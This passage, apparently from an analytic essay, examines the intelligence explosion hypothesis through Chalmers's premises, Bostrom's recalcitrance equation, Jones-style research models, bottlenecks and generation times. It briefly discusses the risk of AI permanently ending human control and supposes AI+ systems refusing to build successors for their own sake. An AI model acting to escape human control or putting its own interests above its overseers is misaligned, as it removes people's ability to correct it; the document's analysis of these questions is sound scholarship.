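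The evidence from the other three fields has a different weakness. A drilling success rate cannot exceed 100%, a protein score cannot exceed 100, and a forecast error cannot fall below zero. None of these measures could grow exponentially for long, however good the systems became, so their lack of exponential growth is weak evidence about intelligence.

Hardware is also only one input. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. Deep Blue later needed far more computing power to beat him. The difference is better software, which Thorstad's comparison with transistor counts leaves out, even though an intelligence explosion would probably begin with software.

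Thorstad's demand for an explanation is harder to meet. Changing the scale can produce large multiples. In 2021 the chess program Stockfish was rated 3,547, and the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. That 665-point gap corresponds to odds of about 46 to 1. But few people would call Stockfish 46 times as intelligent as Carlsen, even at chess, and the figure doesn't measure Stockfish's ability to design a better chess program. Proponents need a measure that predicts how good a system is at AI research, which they cannot get by taking a logarithm.

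### When only the measurement becomes infinite

A measure can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. A program can be rated similarly, by the average number of steps it takes per mistake, which is ten if it gets 90% of its steps right. At 99% the average is 100, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. At 100% the average is infinite, although the program has only gone from very few mistakes to none.

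Ord describes such cases with a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that a different choice removes it. It was a coordinate singularity, which exists only in the measurement. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, because no change of coordinates removes it. An infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because the same performance, measured as the percentage of correct steps, is 100.

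Hutter gives a similar example from chess. Chess ability has an upper limit because a perfect way to play exists, though no real computer could work it out in full. If we set that limit at 1 and a program's ability, *I*, rises steadily towards it, nothing explodes. But the same progress measured as 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

Marcus Hutter thinks general intelligence may have an upper limit. He and Shane Legg defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it from 0 to 1 by averaging performance over all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. An explosion could still do harm even if there is a limit, because humans may be far below it. Hutter adds that a tiny lead near the top might be decisive,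 just as a split second can decide a race.

Ord applies the distinction to one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon estimates the longest task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Ord considers it somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test, however long the task. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve harder problems with less computing power.

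According to Ord, METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours, and METR says its current test cannot estimate time horizons beyond that. A rapidly rising time horizon is good evidence that AI is becoming more useful, but even a time horizon heading for infinity would not show that intelligence was too.

### What does not depend on the scale

Some claims remain true when the scale changes. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, the other does too, as with a quantity and its logarithm. On the four-year hyperbola, for example, computing speed and the number of doublings so far both become infinite at the end of year four. So if growth reaches infinity by a fixed date on one scale, it does so on every similar scale.

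This result is less useful than it sounds, because almost nobody predicts a real infinity. The more common claim, that growth will be super-exponential, does depend on the scale. If a quantity's exponent grows exponentially, the quantity grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. Whether research has diminishing returns also depends on the scale, because the gains from each round may shrink on one scale and grow on another.

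This also affects the clear version of the singularity hypothesis given earlier, in which the percentage rate of progress rises. If a chess program gains 40 Elo points every year, its percentage rate of improvement falls when measured in Elo but stays constant when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. People who disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating may therefore agree about what every system can do and differ only in how they assign numbers to it.

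Comparing dates avoids this problem. Suppose human researchers working alone would have taken ten years to build an AI that can do everything on a certain list, and AI assistance cuts this to one year. Research has then gone ten times faster, whatever numbers we attach to the abilities on the list. Ord notes that such a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even though the shape of the curve would not change. However, this method requires an estimate of how fast people would have gone alone, which is difficult to make.

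Another option is to count something with natural units, such as how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. Twice as many workers is a meaningful ratio, and several recent models of recursive self-improvement track this kind of efficiency. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI workers could also research how to make their successors more intelligent.

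## Does the philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion succeed?

Good set out the intelligence explosion in a few lines and thought it beyond question. Chalmers rebuilt the argument as a series of numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence in his strict sense, as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. The argument goes as follows:

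1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would count. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose such long periods to make the premises easier to defend. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would probably exist by 2100 but would be surprising before 2040.

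### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate any machine in detail, and a simulated brain that behaved like a human would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

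Some philosophers doubt that a simulated brain would understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by judging intelligence only on what a system does, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Others, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, argue that no computer can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the AI in his argument need not be a computer in the usual sense. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers might learn to use it too.

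The evolutionary argument is weaker, and Chalmers gave it a secondary role in his 2012 reply to critics. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Any creature that can ask about the odds must live where intelligence did evolve, so our existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. This weakness matters less now because the AI systems that contribute to AI research in 2026 came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possible route.

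The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or more training. Chalmers expects human-level AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

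*Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an overview of the journal symposium on Chalmers's article, reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that any of the proposed methods would be extendible. For example, he thought hardware breakthroughs were too irregular for anyone to rely on the next one. Chalmers answered that the second premise requires only a small extension, from roughly human level to slightly above the best human. This is a good answer for the second premise, but the third requires much more.

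### Why the steps must not shrink

Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creators, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers claims that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, that AI₂ can do the same, and so on. Enough steps of at least that size will reach AI++. He suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

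Chalmers expects the steps to continue because of the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine the first can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the second can design.

Without the thesis, machines could keep improving forever without coming near superintelligence. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … grows with every term but never passes 2, because each new term covers only half of the remaining distance. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10% gain followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on. A system that starts at 100 would rise to 110, 115.5 and about 118.4, and its successors would never pass 121.4.

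Steps can also keep shrinking without their total approaching a ceiling. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to refute the third premise. It also matters how fast they diminish and how many generations fit into the few decades that Chalmers allows.

The proportionality thesis does not cover how long a generation takes. At one year each, 49 generations would meet Chalmers's deadline. If each took twice as long as the one before, starting at one year, the first ten would take 1,023 years. He addresses this by assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, which should speed up their design work too.

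Even a 10% gain every year would be only exponential growth. Chalmers's main argument could therefore show that superintelligence will arrive without showing that each round of improvement speeds up the next. To show that, he needs either the separate argument for a speed explosion or more than proportionate returns.

For Chalmers's argument, it would be enough for proportionality to hold for one kind of system over a few dozen generations. The process could also start with a system much less intelligent than humans if it were good enough at designing better systems, though in 2010 Chalmers saw no clear example of one. This possibility matters more now that AI abilities are so uneven.

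Chalmers also considers whether intelligence has a ceiling or designers will get stuck. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence. A process of small improvements could still get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, but Chalmers replies that designers can see a better design some distance away and move to it directly. These arguments are reasonable grounds for expecting that something above human level is possible, but much weaker grounds for expecting every generation to improve by the same proportion.

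### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers thinks that if no singularity happens, the most likely reason is that people or machines will not want one. Governments might ban the research, or people might lose interest. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that successors would be bad for them. When Chalmers discussed government bans with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

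His other defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers admits that a shortage could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability. Suppose that AI systems could design much better chips but nobody could build the factories. If this counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if superintelligence never arrives. The exception for defeaters makes the argument easier to defend, but the conclusion is not a forecast until someone estimates how likely the defeaters are.

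### The first critics

Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had left his key terms undefined. This matters most for the third premise, because whether each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Other critics accepted the terms but disputed the reasoning.

McDermott argued that the case for the third premise is unsound, because a series of improvements that get exponentially smaller will approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since each improvement must be at least δ. This reply is logically correct, but McDermott can instead deny that a machine will always be able to create a successor better by δ. Chalmers accepts that this is the important question. He wrote that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible.

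Chalmers was also mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the thesis. Awret reports that one commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did suggest that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers's reply to him deals with other points, such as Aleksander's claim that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a superior one.

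Chalmers also replied to McDermott that even if no machine could have much better algorithms than ours, machines could still be very fast and very numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, with its hundreds of geniuses, achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us, but it would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. Chalmers gave no evidence that hardware could reach that speed.

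Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tried to refute the argument with the mathematics of computation. Ordinary computers can solve the same class of problems as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Bringsjord argued that such machines can never create a machine that can solve a larger class of problems, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++.

Chalmers gave four answers. The first is that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it. The second is that a machine that can manipulate the physical world might assemble something more powerful than itself, if nature allows such things to exist. The other two respond to Bringsjord's belief that humans already belong to the higher class. Chalmers replied that there is little reason to think so,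 and that if humans do belong to it, engineers could presumably use the same natural processes in a machine. The first answer is enough to defeat the main objection, because superintelligence as Chalmers defines it does not require a new computational class.

Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, made a different objection in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter in the collection that Eden and colleagues edited. They argue that a rational person should believe in such a momentous future event only on the basis of direct observation or a formally valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. They conclude that people believe in the singularity on faith, though they do not deny that it may happen.

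Chalmers's argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises has to accept the conclusion. Bringsjord and his co-authors point out that the first premise is not certain, because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. But the most lenient version of their own standard requires only that each premise be probable. That version is too lenient in one respect, because premises that are each probable can be improbable together. If each of Chalmers's premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34%.

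A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been training teachers for thousands of years without any such explosion.

Chalmers replied that we may be unable to train the first superteacher, and that proportionality may fail for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better. The limits of pupils' brains may also cause diminishing returns. A proponent can answer that machine designers can give the next "pupil" a bigger brain. This is a fair answer, but it needs evidence from machine design. The form of Good's argument is not enough, because an argument of the same form leads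 to a false conclusion about teachers.

### The example of Turing

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is brief. He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. As support, he compares Turing with an average human. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

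Thorstad objects that this is a single, favourable example. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when many of the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad accepts that early research can bring constant or increasing returns, but he doubts that such returns will last through many rounds of self-improvement, and an example from the 1930s or 1940s cannot show that they will.

His other objection is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If intelligence and design ability can vary separately in people, an increase in one need not bring a proportionate increase in the other.

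Chalmers could drop intelligence and restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad replies that the Turing example would then fail for two reasons: it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing was arguably enormously better than an average person at designing computers. Thorstad is right on both points. The example shows that one gifted designer can matter a great deal, which is a different claim from proportionality. A proper test would follow several generations of machines that each helped to design the next, and no such machines existed when Chalmers was writing.

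### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces proportionality with two quantities that can change separately. As Thorstad presents it, the central equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The equation is therefore true by definition, just as the time a journey takes is its distance divided by its speed. Whether there is an explosion depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change as intelligence, *I*, increases. In the table below, *k* is a constant and d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which intelligence grows.

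| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | d*I*/d*t* = *k* | Linear |
| Proportional to *I* | Constant | d*I*/d*t* = *kI* | Exponential |
| Proportional to *I* | Proportional to 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *kI*² | Hyperbolic |

In the first case, people do all the work at a steady rate, and the system gains the same amount every month. In the second, the system does the work itself, so a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and the doubling time is constant at about 0.69/*k*. In the third, a system that is twice as intelligent does twice as much work, and each further unit of intelligence takes half as much work to gain, so it improves four times as fast.

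Solving the third equation gives

1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ − *kt*,

where *I*₀ is the starting level. The quantity 1/*I* falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero, *I* is infinite. Intelligence has doubled when 1/*I* has fallen halfway, so the first doubling takes exactly half of the time to infinity. If infinity comes at 18 months, the first doubling comes at nine.

Thorstad gives different figures for Bostrom's model: a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase in 17.9 months and infinity at 18. They do not fit the third equation, but they do fit a model in which human researchers keep working alongside the machine. Suppose the humans contribute a constant effort *c*, which on its own doubles the machine's intelligence every 18 months. If recalcitrance is 1/*I*, this means that d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Once the machine adds an effort equal to its own intelligence, the equation becomes

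d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*c* + *I*).

If we start the clock when the machine contributes as much as the humans, so that *I* = *c*, the solution is

*I*/*I*₀ = 1 / (2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1),

with *t* in months. Intelligence then doubles at 7.47 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.97 months and becomes infinite at exactly 18. Thorstad's figures are therefore sound, apart from a slight rounding down of the second. But his description of the model makes optimization power simply proportional to intelligence, which would give the nine-month doubling.

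Bostrom called a take-off "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, so an 18-month explosion would be only moderate. He thought it highly likely that the take-off would be fast or moderate.

### Is recalcitrance falling?

Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad has three objections to them. The first is that Bostrom infers too much from plausible events. For example, once engineers had emulated one brain, they could simplify the emulation to make it run faster, or emulate other people. They could give an AI the contents of the Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements could be rapid at first, but he points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and he sees no reason to think the improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence.

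The second objection is that some of Bostrom's reasons only restate the hypothesis. Bostrom suggests that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence, or that AI systems might pass a threshold of general reasoning beyond which they could rapidly improve themselves. Either could happen, but someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion will doubt these suggestions for the same reasons.

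The third objection concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, a rate he considers roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software. If so, recalcitrance would have fallen in proportion to 1/*I*, as the hyperbola requires. Thorstad replies that intelligence has not doubled whenever hardware did, and that the effort was far from constant. He cites an economic study that found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

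Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, and that Bostrom's equation would then not give even exponential growth. This conclusion does not follow from the 18-fold figure alone, because recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit, while the 18-fold increase is in the effort needed per doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000.

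If *I* is the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell roughly in proportion to 1/*I*^0.8, a little more slowly than Bostrom assumed. With optimization power still proportional to *I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^1.8, and *I* still reaches infinity at a finite date. A decline in research productivity at the rate found for computer chips would not prevent hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's model.

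Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds just one point of intelligence, and a machine's research effort is proportional to its points, then the effort needed per point has risen 18-fold and growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad says. The two calculations use the same history of chips but make different assumptions about how much research a machine with better hardware can do. Bostrom's model produces an intelligence explosion if a machine with twice the hardware does twice the research, for example by running twice as many copies of an AI researcher, but not if it does only slightly more.

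Neither calculation is a forecast. Bostrom's equation assumes that design effort improves machines immediately, without waiting for experiments or new factories. Ord argues that growth can reach infinity only if the time each round of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero, but Bostrom's equation has no term for that time. The equation helps show what an explosion would require, but Bostrom gives little evidence that those requirements will be met.

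### How much survives in the weak version

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the singularity hypothesis against Thorstad and other recent critics. They use data on machine learning and a mathematical model to argue that strong growth is plausible. They also argue that most of the philosophical criticism does little to undermine the less demanding weak version of the hypothesis.

Thorstad's paper partly supports the second defence. He writes that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against claims of growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. The weak version doesn't need proportionality to hold for 49 generations, and its supporters can accept that every gain will be smaller than the one before.

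Shrinking gains can still produce a large change if the first ones are large. Suppose the first round of improvement doubles a system's capability, the second adds 50%, the third 25%, and so on. Capability never reaches five times its starting level, so there is no explosion in Good's sense. But if each round takes six months, capability more than quadruples in two years. Chalmers's series also halved the gain at each step, but its total gain was only about 21% because it began with 10%. The size and speed of the first few gains therefore matter more to the weak version than whether they continue forever.

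Thorstad's comparison with population growth also works better against the strong version than the weak one. He notes that world population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, fast enough that one famous model predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations instead projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad calls the overall effect relatively modest. It is modest compared with infinite growth, but the population would still be roughly seven times larger than in 1900. A similar increase in AI capability within a few years could be very hard for governments to manage.

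The weak version still needs evidence that the first gains will be large and quick. It also gives less support to the conclusion many proponents care about most, that AI might permanently end human control. Thorstad welcomes arguments for this danger that do not rely on the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks they have more to prove. If progress is slower, competitors have more time to catch up and people have more time to react, so it is harder to show that one AI system would come to dominate the world. It is also harder to show that less powerful systems could cause a catastrophe on that scale. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying as the strong one depends on meeting both challenges.

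Thorstad adds that if the danger is further away, there is less reason to act now, because later generations will know more and safety work on today's systems may become irrelevant. This argument has less force against the weak version, because the rapid progress that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson describe would come after AI became able to contribute to AI research, and it could already do so by late 2026.

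## What kind of growth would self-improvement have to produce?

Bostrom's equation doesn't specify how quickly AI research gets harder or how much more research a better machine can do. Economists have a standard model of research with a separate number for each, and these two numbers determine whether progress in the model slows down, stays exponential or reaches infinity in a finite time.

### The standard model of research

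The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how whole economies grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it in their analysis of AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that the same computers can do twice as much AI work when *A* doubles. If *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant, *A* grows at the rate

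d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

λ measures how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) gave a reason to think that λ could exceed 1 for machines. The parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than human colleagues can, so a machine *n* times as large might do much more than *n* times as much science.

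The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, each doubling of *A* multiplies the effort needed for a further 1% gain by 2^β, so the effort stays the same if β is 0 and doubles if β is 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because the number of researchers has grown with the population.

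AI could supply a growing workforce in another way. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that a data centre can run 1,000 of them. Once their software is twice as efficient, the same data centre can run 2,000. Research labour is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. If *C* stays fixed, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, with *p* = 1 + λ − β,

where *k* is a constant. Growth is slower than exponential if *p* is below 1, exponential if *p* is exactly 1, and hyperbolic, and therefore singular, if *p* is above 1.

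The exponent *p* is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. This is the same as saying that the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. For example, if λ is 1 and β is ½, then *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.5. (Ord writes *r* for the exponent *p*, so in his notation this example has an *r* of 1.5.)

Two kinds of feedback contribute to *p*. Past progress changes how hard the next step is, which adds 1 − β, and it provides more AI labour, which adds λ. Cunningham and colleagues extend the rule to models with more feedback loops. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power, only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

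### A small change in the exponent

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.69 per year, so that *A* doubles every year when *p* is 1. The table compares this case with exponents slightly below and slightly above 1.

| Time | *A* if *p* = 0.9 | *A* if *p* = 1 | *A* if *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 5 years | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 years | 194 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 14.4 years | about 1,000 | about 22,000 | infinite |

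Each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before when *p* is 0.9, and about 7% less time when *p* is 1.1. The difference is barely noticeable after a year, but it compounds with each doubling.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the time *A* takes to reach infinity, which is 1/(*k*(*p* − 1)) if *A* starts at 1. If *p* were 1.01, this would take 144 years. After 14.4 years *A* would be about 38,000, less than twice the exponential figure. A singularity in the equation is therefore not necessarily urgent, and a process without one can still bring a thousandfold improvement in 14 years.

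The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes to produce a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if knowledge improves each computer and increases the number of computers, total power is proportional to the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent above 1 gives the same result, though the date moves further away as the exponent approaches 1.

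If d*A*/d*t* is proportional to a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Growth can be faster than exponential without being singular if, for example, d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*. The growth rate itself then rises exponentially, as Kurzweil expects, but *A* stays finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. A slightly stronger or weaker effect would move growth out of this narrow range.

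### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing gets harder in a pond that nobody restocks. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He expects AIs doing research to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

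The eighteen-fold rise in the effort behind Moore's law, which Thorstad uses as evidence, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They measured effort as the number of skilled people each year's research spending could have hired. Their estimates of the rise range from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on whose spending they count. They also found falling research productivity in most of their studies of crops and medicine, and in more than 85% of a sample of companies. They calculate that research effort in the United States as a whole has to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

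This is strong evidence that β is usually above 0. But singular growth only requires β to be smaller than λ. With λ set at 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the US economy. That makes *r* 5 for chips, which is far above the threshold, and about 0.3 for the economy, which is far below it.

The two values of β lead to opposite results once AI supplies the labour. Suppose *A* has risen a thousandfold, so that there are a thousand times as many AI researchers. With the β for chips, each researcher contributes a quarter as much to the growth rate of *A* as before, but together they raise that rate about 250-fold. With the β for the whole economy, each contributes about one 16-billionth as much as before, and growth almost stops.

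Moore's law is therefore a poor example for Thorstad, as it is in Bostrom's model. According to Bloom and colleagues, research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies increased their research so much, not because the ideas ran out unusually fast. Constant effort would have used up the easy ideas much more slowly. But a low β for chips does not show that β is low for AI software. Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is on proponents, who need evidence that β is below λ for AI research in particular and will stay there while AI improves by several orders of magnitude.

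### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process made of several steps cannot finish before its slowest step. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. However fast that part becomes, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for planning and programming and one for experiments that AI cannot shorten. If AI does the planning and programming 100 times faster, those nine months shrink to less than three days, but the project still takes over a month, so it is only about nine times faster. Further improvements in AI could save less than three more days. In the standard model, this means λ falls towards 0 as AI labour becomes plentiful, and *p* falls towards 1 − β. Growth that began above the threshold then drops below it.

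For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration may be short-lived. They list several possible bottlenecks, including human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, computing power for experiments, and high-quality data. Whether a shortage stops progress depends on how well researchers can replace the scarce input with something else. In the example, AI researchers with plenty of time to think might design experiments that take a week instead of a month, or test their ideas on smaller models. If AI increases economic output, some of the extra money could also pay for more computers and data.

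As Thorstad argues, a single bottleneck is enough to limit the speed-up, but the limit may be high. If AI could shorten all but 1% of the work, research could still go up to 100 times faster. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against unlimited acceleration but a weaker one against a dangerous burst of progress. Finding out how much a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research requires measurement.

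Physical limits restrict how far *A* can rise as well as how fast. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Jafari and colleagues convert limits on power, memory and bandwidth into ceilings on the growth of AI capability. One such limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At room temperature, it would allow a one-gigawatt data centre to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. That is about 35 trillion times the number of calculations per second that Kurzweil attributes to the brain, although a single calculation can erase many bits.

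Such a ceiling rules out infinite growth but still allows an enormous increase. Ord notes that an explosion might stop well before it reached the limits of physics. The best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible AI of any design, or the training data might lack information that some skills require. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

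### The time that each round takes

Like Bostrom's equation, the standard model leaves out the time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In practice, a company may have to train a new model before an improvement can help with research. Even a fixed delay of this kind prevents a singularity.

If *p* is 2, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year, the continuous equation makes *A* infinite after exactly one year. But if researchers can use their improvements only once a year, when a new model is ready, *A* grows by its own square each year, rising from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, and the increase in the fifth year is equivalent to doubling about every five weeks. *A* still never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains only finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount.

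For *A* to reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord proves that growth is singular if this sum is finite and *A* rises without limit as the rounds continue. Both conditions are required.

If successive rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if *A* rises by an astronomical factor in every round. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 101 years. *A* then becomes infinite by that time even if the gains shrink from round to round, as in 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ …. In Ord's model, singular growth depends much more on shortening the rounds than on making each one more productive.

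The four-year hyperbola meets both conditions. Ord traces the idea to Solomonoff, whose own equations were more complicated. In them, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The equations reach infinity after roughly 5, 11 or 21 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the scientific community to become at least a hundred times larger, but not infinite.

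A minimum generation time removes the singularity. Suppose no round of the four-year hyperbola can take less than three months. The first four rounds still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, so computing speed has risen sixteenfold after three years and nine months. From then on speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. At year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, speed is 32 times its starting level. At year 10 it is more than 500 million times that level.

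Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Developing a new way to make chips may take decades, and improving a model's main training process may take months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. AI could shorten the slower loops considerably, for example by finding faster ways to train models, but it would be surprising if it could shorten them without limit.

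### Phases of an explosion

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases if there is a minimum generation time and each round improves *A* by a fixed proportion. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off.

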